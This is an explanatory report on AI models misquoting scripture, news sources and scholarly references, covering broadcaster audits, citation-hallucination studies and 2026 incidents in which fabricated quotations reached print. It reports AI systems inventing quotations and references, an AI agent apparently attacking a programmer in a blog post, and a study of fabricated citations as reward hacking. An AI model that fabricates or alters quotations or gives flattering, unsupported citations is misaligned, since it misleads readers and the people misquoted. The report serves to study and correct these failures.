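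### A genuine verse under a false reference

People often see scripture on social media as an image of a verse and its reference on a decorated background. In *Visual Sanad*, Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026) tested whether models that read images notice when the reference is false. They paired each of 100 verses in English translation with its true reference and three false ones, which pointed to a nearby verse, a distant verse in the same chapter, and a verse elsewhere with similar vocabulary. They rendered every pair in six designs, some with a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation", which made 2,400 images.

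GPT-5.5 accepted none of the false references and rejected almost none of the genuine ones. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 4.7% of the false references, GPT-4o 14.9% and GPT-4.1 15.9%. The eight open-weight models accepted between 52% and 99%. Most of them called nearly every image valid, so their high scores on the genuine references are little evidence that they can tell genuine references from false ones.

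The weak models failed because they lacked reliable knowledge of which words belong to which reference, not because they misread the images. Every model transcribed the displayed reference correctly at least 99.8% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 24% of false references that pointed to a verse with similar vocabulary and 18% of those to a nearby verse, but only 3% of those to a distant verse in the same chapter.

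The effect of the design varied. A "verified" header raised one model's acceptance of false references from 69% to 89%, but the Islamic version of the header lowered another model's from 51% to 34%. Warning the models to ignore decoration and headers made several of them reject more images, including genuine ones. With the warning, Qwen3-VL-32B's false acceptances fell from 52% to 43%, but it became slightly worse overall at telling true references from false ones.

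Abtahi and colleagues recommend that a system retrieve the verse at the displayed reference before judging the image, or abstain if it cannot. The lookup in Fanar-Sadiq could supply that verse, and software could then compare it with the text in the image, but the comparison works only if both come from the same edition. The audit used Sahih International, an English translation that puts words added by the translators in brackets. The researchers removed only the brackets, but an early version of their data had accidentally deleted the bracketed words too.

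### Choosing an edition

The Qur'an has a highly standardised text, but developers still have to choose which version their software uses. Most printed copies follow a reading called Hafs, while the Warsh reading is common in North and West Africa. In the opening chapter, God is "Master" of the Day of Judgment in Hafs and "King" in Warsh, because the Arabic words differ in the length of one vowel. A checker that compared quotations with only one reading would mark the other as a misquotation.

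The problem is much larger for the Bible because most people read it in translation. Psalm 23 begins "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want" in the King James Version. The New Revised Standard Version has a comma in place of the semicolon, and the current New International Version has "I lack nothing". Each is an exact quotation of its edition. The 1984 New International Version had "I shall not be in want", so the name of the translation isn't always enough to identify the wording.

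References depend on the edition too. John 5:4 is a full verse in the King James Version, but the New International Version moves it to a footnote. Someone who checked a correct King James quotation against the newer text might conclude that a chatbot had invented the verse. Psalm 23, the shepherd psalm, is Psalm 22 in many older Catholic Bibles, which follow the Latin numbering.

These details matter for the best-known figures on biblical misquotation, which come from Bobby Gruenewald, chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. He said in an interview in Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder* that the best model misquotes the most widely indexed versions "at least 15% of the time", and that the figure was as high as 60% for some models. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) repeated these numbers in March, so they predate the newest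 models.

The interview does not include the models' names, the prompts, the number of verses or the scoring rules, and YouVersion does not appear to have published a method. Gruenewald said that some of the errors may be commas or small changes in wording, but argued that every word and punctuation mark matters in a translation. That is a reasonable standard for a Bible publisher, but without a breakdown nobody can tell how many of the errors changed the meaning. The figures are best read as a warning from someone well placed to see the problem.

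Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) reports better results from six earlier recall tests, run in December 2024. The largest models, including Llama 405B and GPT-4o, recalled verses and chapters accurately. Medium-sized models sometimes paraphrased or combined translations, and small ones often mixed up translations or made up text. The two accounts may differ because the tests used different verses or treated punctuation differently.

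A useful test would name the translation and its year in the prompt, and state in advance whether punctuation counts. Developers of a system that looks up verses need to make the same choices and get permission to reproduce the text, since many modern translations are under copyright. Gruenewald said YouVersion would help developers get access to reliable texts if their models could quote the Bible consistently. But a lookup system can't meet that condition first, because it needs the text to quote accurately.

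### Interpretation and rulings

Many people who ask a chatbot about scripture want help understanding it. About half of the questions about Christianity on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. Mbah, in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*, reports that American pastors overwhelmingly worry about AI misinterpreting the Bible, but most do not want it to avoid difficult theological questions. A chatbot has to use its own words to answer such questions.

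Even choosing which verse to quote can involve interpretation. Ziani describes a question about which verse makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer was 2:183, which states that fasting has been prescribed for believers. The model gave 2:185, which commands those present in the month of Ramadan to fast. The official scoring counted this as an error, although Ziani considers both answers defensible.

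Specialists also disagree about relevance. For another part of IslamicEval, three Qur'an specialists judged whether passages answered a question. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and hadith specialists' agreement was 0.24. A database can guarantee a passage's wording, but these specialists often differed on whether the passage answered the question.

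Schools of Islamic law also draw different rulings from the same texts. When they disagree on how to divide an estate, Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator shows the competing results side by side. For other rulings, its instructions require the model to separate the ruling from the evidence and to acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict. Abbas and colleagues state that the system does not replace qualified scholars or issue binding rulings. On 2,000 questions about Islamic law and finance, the grading model accepted 65.1% of the system's answers, well above the 44.5% for Fanar alone. About a third were still not accepted, even though the system could consult legal texts and quote the Qur'an exactly.

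## Invented and altered quotations in news

Readers have less chance of noticing when a chatbot misquotes a politician or a union leader than when it misquotes scripture. They can look up a verse in a printed Bible or Qur'an, but a politician's or union leader's remark may exist in only one article or recording.

### What quotation marks promise

In a news story, quotation marks signal that the speaker used those words. But a New York Law Journal column on libel claims that most journalists change quotations much of the time, and without malice.

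*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on how far a journalist can alter a quotation. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over six quotations in her profile of him. According to the encyclopedia article *Masson v. Malcolm et al*, Malcolm worked from 40 hours of tape and typed notes of unrecorded conversations, and she argued that the quotations captured the essence of what he meant. The lower courts agreed that the quotations were substantially true or a rational interpretation.

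The U.S. Supreme Court was less forgiving, because nothing in the profile warned readers that the quotations might not reproduce real conversations, and the magazine had a reputation for careful fact-checking, so readers could take the quotations at face value. But the Court also held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning.

The Court treated two of the altered quotations differently. Masson said on tape that he "just liked" the name Moussaieff, and Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better". The Court considered that difference immaterial. He also said on tape that two senior analysts saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", but the profile quoted him as saying he was "like an intellectual gigolo". The Court left that quotation and four others to a jury. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's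 *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

Newsrooms usually hold quotations to a stricter standard than libel law does, because editors check the exact words as well as the meaning. A chatbot's quotation can fail the newsroom standard alone or both standards.

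### Audits by the BBC and other broadcasters

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics rated 362 responses and found significant problems in 51% of them, including missing context and opinions presented as fact. The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its website, but it lifted the block for the test (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*), so lack of permission can't explain the errors.

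The best-known error rate for quotations, 13%, comes from 62 responses that quoted the BBC. In these, the journalists found eight quotations that the assistants had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. The sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 23%. ChatGPT made none of the eight errors. Nieman Lab mentions that Perplexity misquoted a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne after his death.

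The BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). They found a significant problem in 45% of responses. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, found in 31% of responses, and 20% of responses had significant errors of fact or quotation.

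Of the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in it. Gemini's rate was 20%. Copilot's was only 4%, and it also quoted least often. Some of the errors look like this:

| Assistant | What it put in quotation marks | What the speaker or source had |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Union members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" | They "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" (as much as £8,000) "with no mitigation" |
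| Perplexity | "EU membership criteria remain unmet" (on Türkiye) | "EU membership criteria are not up for negotiation" |
| ChatGPT | "stupid trade war" (Justin Trudeau) | "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
| ChatGPT | "balanced and fair" (Volodymyr Zelensky) | The same words, from his economy minister Yulia Svyrydenko |
| Gemini | "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" (on Viktor Orbán) | Nothing of the kind in the cited article |

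In the union quotation, Perplexity replaced nearly every important word with a synonym but kept the figure of £8,000. Llama-2 similarly kept the main sense but lost the wording when researchers switched off its token heads. A court applying the *Masson* test might well accept the change to the union quotation, but an editor would not, partly because the union leader chose the word "savage" and "drastic" is much milder. The Türkiye quotation fails both the court's test and the editor's, because criteria can be unmet and still be open to negotiation.

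The Trudeau error probably began with human journalists. Radio-Canada's reviewer noted that several outlets had said Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. ChatGPT seems to have moved the closing quotation mark. Software that only checks whether the words appear in the source would miss the Svyrydenko error.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they are lobbying for tighter rules on AI companies. This matters little for the quotations, since the report prints many of the originals and readers can compare them. It is a better reason to be cautious about looser categories such as missing context. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material may also have led the assistants to less suitable sources than they would otherwise have chosen.

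Between the two tests, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions. It is unclear whether quotations improved, because the rates of 13% and 12% come from different mixes of languages and broadcasters, and the later test also counted genuine words attributed to the wrong speaker.

The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 study. That study's figures describe assistants that their developers have since replaced, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o.

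### Finding the article behind exact words

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools exact excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They tested each tool on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

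*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

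Some of the failures were unavoidable. Several publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and in those cases the researchers wanted the tool to admit it could not find the article. They also ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot this way. Still, the practical lesson of the test is that an ordinary search engine is a better way to check a suspicious quotation than asking another chatbot where it came from.

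None of the companies argued that the prompts or product versions in these tests were unfair. OpenAI replied to both the BBC and the Tow Center with a general statement about helping users discover quality content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". It also told the Tow Center that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft told the Tow Center that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. CJR notes that neither company addressed the specific findings and that the other companies did not respond.

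### Same-day news in 2026

A year later, chatbots had become much better at finding facts in the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them from 9 to 22 February 2026 on 2,100 questions, in six languages, about BBC articles published the same day. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation. With web search on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, although it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write the questions. Grok 4 got 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

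Multiple choice is easier than ordinary use because the correct answer is on the screen. On 6 April, the researchers put one day's questions to the chatbots both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70% and 71% without them. The fall was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, graded the open-ended answers on meaning rather than wording, so an answer could misquote a speaker and still pass.

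Suzgun and colleagues also classified the 1,497 errors from the main test. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 33% it had found a different source on the same topic with different details. Misreading the right article accounted for only 3%. When a question concerned a speaker's words and the chatbot had not found the article, it sometimes reconstructed an answer from general knowledge of the subject. Many invented quotations plausibly arise this way, since a model can easily imitate what a union leader usually says about pay.

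Retrieval is a particular problem for quotations because chatbots often can't or don't use the original article. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never cited the BBC, probably in part because it restricts their crawlers. They could still answer most questions from other coverage of the same events. Other outlets usually repeat a casualty figure accurately, but they may shorten or translate a quotation. The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, and often answered Hindi questions from English sources.

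Users can also introduce the error. When the researchers added a false detail to a question, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the model. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, the highest rate of any tested. A chatbot may therefore confirm a misquotation when someone half remembers a quotation and asks for its context.

### How false quotations reached print

In three incidents in 2026, professional writers who knew a good deal about AI or the news business failed to catch invented or altered quotations.

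On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code. The article attributed the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found no such sentence there. Shambaugh had never spoken to the site. He wrote in a follow-up post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed".

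Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. His statement, printed in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, explains where the quotations came from. He was ill and working from bed, and he tried an AI tool that was meant to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why and got a paraphrase, which ended up in his notes as quotations. He did not check them against the blog before using them in his draft, and his co-author trusted them.

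Either author or an editor could have found the error in a minute or two by searching the text of the blog. The site retracted the article and later dismissed Edwards, as Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Its published policy now bars reporters from using AI tools to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, according to a summary by zdw, *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*. That rule would have prevented this error, but it also bans safe tools, such as software that copies a passage straight from the page. The policy's requirement to check every quotation against the original therefore seems more useful.

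The freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter. Vandermeersch was a "Journalism and Society" fellow at the newspaper group Mediahuis and a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch paper *NRC*. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he misquoted, includes his explanation that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries, and "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have paraphrased. Mediahuis suspended him.

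This explanation is incomplete. One post attributed quotations from eight experts to a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, but the CJR article says none of them appeared in that issue. Van den Bos could not find the quotations elsewhere. Without quotation marks, the post would still have attributed opinions to eight people who may never have expressed them. Searching the issue for their names would have been enough to catch this. When the CJR writer searched for the source of the remark attributed to her, Google's AI Overviews pointed her to someone else's speech on a different subject.

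Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of what is real, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter phoned him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous defence researcher. In his essay *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations did not hold up. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language.

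Rosenbaum believes that AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. If so, checking them when he first collected them would not have caught these errors, and someone needed to compare every quotation in the final proofs with its source. His theory fits altered quotations better than invented ones, and he writes that the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book attributed to her. That quotation may have entered earlier, with a summary or a search result. He also recalls that editors caught errors such as dead links and false identification numbers for papers, which resemble the fabricated references in scholarly writing, but the quotations that they missed read well.

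Rosenbaum corrected Swisher's quotation for the new edition and confirmed it with her by text message. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Masson said that in the 1980s he asked the magazine's fact-checker to let him review his quotations before publication, and that she never got back to him. The fact-checker disputed his account. Asking the speaker is slower than searching a text, but it is sometimes the only way to check a quotation from an unrecorded interview.

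### When a model has the gist but not the words

When a model has only the gist of what someone said, it should try to open the source and copy the exact words, preferably with software that inserts or matches the text automatically. If it can't, it should leave out the quotation marks and use reported speech, which doesn't claim to give the speaker's exact words. For the pay dispute, it could leave out "savage" and write that the union's general secretary said members could not afford cuts of up to £8,000, with a link to the article.

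Reported speech also remains recognizable as a paraphrase when someone copies it into their notes. A paraphrase written in the first person, as though the speaker were talking, looks like a quotation once it is outside the chat, even if the chatbot called it a summary two lines earlier. This may be what went wrong in Edwards's notes. If a user asks for the exact words, the model should explain that it has only a paraphrase and say where the original is likely to be.

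A paraphrase still has to be accurate. In the BBC's first test, Gemini wrote, without quotation marks, that Britain's National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, when it does recommend vaping. The *Masson* standard is sensible here, since it lets a paraphrase change any of the words as long as it does not materially change the meaning. If the model has no source in which a person expressed a view, as with the eight experts in Vandermeersch's post, it should not attribute that view to them.

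Refusing to answer would avoid misquotation too, but it would make a model much less useful, as Copilot's results in the Tow Center test suggest. Most people who ask what a politician said about tariffs want to know the politician's position. An accurate paraphrase with a link gives them that, and anyone who needs the exact words can follow the link.

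## Fabricated references in scholarly writing

In a feature on AI-generated references, *Nature* (2026) describes one that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The reference had a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier for a paper or preprint, did not lead to his preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected that an AI system had made the reference up.

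A bibliographic record lists a work's authors, title, year, place of publication and identifier. It has to be reproduced exactly, because a reworded title is harder to find, and a DOI with one wrong digit leads nowhere or to a different paper. Publishers and libraries already hold the correct text, so software should look up the record and copy it instead of having a model write it.

A careful reader checks whether a cited work exists, whether the citation details are correct, and whether the work supports the claim. Most published error rates cover only existence, which can itself be hard to determine. For example, a strict checker would count Cabanac's reference as an invention, while a lenient one would count it as a real preprint with badly corrupted citation details.

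### References from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations that ten small and mid-sized models produced without web search. The topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. Software searched for each citation in three scholarly databases, scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. By this measure, GPT-5 mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 56.8%.

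The rates depend heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 65 gives rates of 9.3% to 23.8%. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 matches in that range, it found 71. Many of the models' errors were therefore damaged records of real papers, like the one Cabanac saw.

In another respect, the headline rates may be too low. Some of the prompts supplied a list of candidate papers, which makes a model less likely to invent one. This probably explains why the rates were much higher when Naser asked for "seminal" papers (55.0%) or "recent" ones (74.1%).

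Naser also tested whether agreement between models is a sign that a reference is real. When only one model gave a title, the databases contained it 16.5% of the time. This rose to 87.4% for titles that two models gave and 95.6% for those that three or more gave. When a single model was run three times, a citation that appeared in only one run was real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for one that appeared in at least two. Two models seldom invent the same title because there are so many plausible ones, but they have learned many of the same real titles.

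If these figures include the prompts with candidate lists, the shared lists account for some of the agreement. The method also favours famous papers. Half of the confirmed papers from a typical model had at least several hundred citations, while the median in these fields is between 50 and 100, so a real but obscure paper would often fail the test. Agreement is useful for sorting a long list of suggestions, but searching a database for the title takes less work than querying three models, and it also returns the record.

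Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested 13 models and found the same weakness for recent work. They asked the models for references in 40 areas of computer science and got 331,809, about half of which matched no real paper. DeepSeek's model invented 14% of its references, and Tencent's Hunyuan invented 95%. The models invented 27.61% of the references dated 2000, and the share rose with the publication year to 98.75% for 2025.

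This is partly because the models' training data ended before many of the 2025 papers appeared. But the share was already rising for much older papers, which fits the evidence that models reproduce text most accurately when it appears often in their training data. A paper from 2000 has had 25 years to appear in other papers' reference lists.

Looking references up is more reliable than asking a chatbot to check them. When Xu and colleagues gave the same 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, the models judged only 38% correctly on average, worse than guessing.

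Prompts that demand references can make fabrication worse. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often produced unsupported claims. In Naser's study, models gave no citations in 3,030 answers to a control prompt that told them not to cite anything. Naser argues from this that the request for references itself causes fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

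Training may also contribute to fabricated references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether preference training teaches models to add citations because people reward answers that look well supported. It compares versions of the same base model at successive stages of training.

### Are hallucinated references "a thing of the past"?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The most likely basis is a Stanford study from earlier that month, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which checked whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 newer models.

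In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some models still did. Queen and Zou classify the finding as expired, which means that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, in this case to 11% or less.

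In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of responses. Even the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%.

The two studies used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters as much. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite only famous papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for a paper that fitted a particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication from a published article, so a suitable paper may not have existed.

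Declining was the best response to many of these prompts, but only two of the 26 models declined often. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 14.9%. Opus 4.8 also invented papers least often, in 10.2% of all its responses, but when it supplied a reference, it had invented the paper 21.3% of the time.

The headline is therefore roughly right about the newest models when they can choose what to cite. It is too optimistic when someone asks for a source for one particular claim, as authors filling a gap in a draft usually do.

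### Invented web addresses

Language models appear to invent some web addresses even when they can search the web and cite the pages they find. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses in answers from ten systems with search. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the system. They called a broken address stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had an old copy of the page, and hallucinated if it did not. By this test, the systems had invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses.

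The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" addresses may be real pages that it never captured. But none of the broken addresses from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were writing addresses from memory. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, did better. Most of its broken links had once worked, and it had invented only 3.5%. Google's agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%. These systems date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

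Rao and colleagues also released a correction tool called urlhealth. It works like this:

1. The model drafts an answer with links and passes them to the tool.
2. The tool requests each page from its web server. If the page loads, the tool marks the link as live.
3. If the server reports that the page does not exist, the tool looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It marks the link as dead if there is a copy and as probably hallucinated if there is none.
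4. If the server gives any other response, such as blocking the request, the tool marks the link as unknown.
5. The model corrects the links that failed and can run the check again.

On 435 questions from specialists in many fields, the tool reduced the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It helped less with the smaller GPT-5 nano, which kept producing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds. Between 10% and 20% of links were classed as unknown, but most of those sampled opened in an ordinary browser or only blocked automated visits.

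The tool tests only whether a page exists. A model could pass by replacing an invented link with any live page, even an irrelevant one. For future systems, Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would let a model cite only addresses it has visited.

### Real papers with the wrong details

A reference can lead to a real paper and still have the wrong authors. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. They then checked the journal, year and authors. Three models that found real papers about equally often differed widely on the details:

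| Model | Verifiable references | Correct authors, among verifiable references | Every field correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Across all 26 models, 97.1% of verifiable references had the right journal and 95.8% had the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Usually the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. This is probably because citations such as "Smith et al." name only the first author, while the coauthors appear mostly in reference lists.

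Models also get references wrong when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors for 931 papers and asked for a record of each one in BibTeX, a plain-text format that many scientists use to build reference lists. The models searched the web for 97% of the papers. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. The test checked only the first author's surname, so errors in other authors' names didn't count.

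Although all the models had search, they still seemed to rely on memory. They got 92.7% of reference fields right for highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. Many of the errors were omissions, which do less harm than invented details because a writer can see that a field is blank.

The remedy that Rao and Callison-Burch propose is a program called clibib, which fetches records without using a language model. In the version that worked best, searching and correcting are separate stages:

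1. The model searches the web and writes a BibTeX record as usual.
2. Given a DOI or another permanent identifier, clibib requests the official record from the Zotero Translation Server, a service that collects bibliographic data. If that fails, it tries Crossref, a registry of DOIs.
3. The program returns the record as the publisher supplied it.
4. The model compares its own version with the official one and revises it.

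This raised the share of fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision seldom introduced errors into what had been correct (0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single stage). The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, although they checked many of the records against other databases.

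The last step is the weak point because a language model retypes text that the software already has. Pasting the official record into the reference list would avoid copying errors and leave the model only to identify the right paper. That identification also needs checking. One model in the biomedical test gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but its PubMed number belonged to an orthodontics paper. A program that relied on the number would have fetched a perfect record of the wrong work. The program should therefore compare the title in the record with the intended one, and refer the case to a person if the titles differ or it finds no record. Missing records are common in some fields. When the researchers built their answer key, clibib found usable records for only about half of the medical papers.

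### Fabrications in published papers

Authors and editors catch some invented references before publication, so the rates in journals are far lower than those in tests of chatbots. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and three preprint servers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some references impossible to match, so the study counted only the excess over the rate before chatbots. By August 2025, this excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law.

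By one estimate, these sources would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone. A typical affected paper had one or two invented references among many real ones, which suggests that its authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one.

Existing safeguards miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version.

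The share of papers with fabricated references has kept rising. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), another team led by Topaz found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. If newer chatbots do invent fewer references, the improvement may take a while to show in published papers, since months can pass between drafting and publication. More people are also using AI to write.

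Some conferences now check references automatically. *CiteAnchor* (2026) notes that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, two of the largest machine learning conferences, passed suspicious references to human reviewers. This division of labour is sensible because software can search for thousands of titles but often raises false alarms. When Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers, their software flagged 2,530. People spent about a month reviewing these and found that only 739 were invalid.

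### How often people get references wrong

Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers in the same collection had at least one invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models can explain few of the errors in papers from 2020 to 2022, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. AI may have nearly doubled an existing problem at these conferences, although the timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible.

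Many human errors come from copying a bad record. Sixteen of the papers cited the well-known method AugMix under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, which returned the wrong title. The authors were right to copy the record instead of typing it, but the source was unreliable. In a survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted to pasting BibTeX records without checking them.

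People also cite real papers for claims that the papers don't support. This problem was familiar in medicine long before chatbots, and Jergas and Baethge published a meta-analysis of such errors in medical journals in 2015. The conference figures and the counts of invented references exclude these errors, so they understate how often people's references are faulty.

### Whether the work supports the claim

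In a 2023 audit of AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang found 51.5% citation coverage, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These figures are historical, since companies have replaced the systems tested.

Newer benchmarks for deep research agents give mixed results. Rao and colleagues report citation accuracy scores between 78% and 94% on DeepResearch Bench. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality, one of the two areas where systems did worst. The two benchmarks and the 2023 audit all define their scores differently, so comparing them cannot show how much citation support has improved.

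Unsupported claims may matter more than invented papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are not wholly invented. Hosseini also criticised Topaz's audit of published papers for treating all fabrications alike, whether or not a paper's conclusions depended on them. Citing a real paper for a result it never reported can do more damage than inventing a reference for a passing remark, because it can mislead everyone who relies on that result.

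Invented papers are easy to detect because a search for the title finds nothing. When a citation points to a real paper that doesn't match the claim, the title and every other detail of its record check out, so someone has to read the paper to notice the mismatch. Of 75 researchers in the survey who used AI tools, 13 said they cited papers AI had suggested without reading them.

### Invented quotations from judgments

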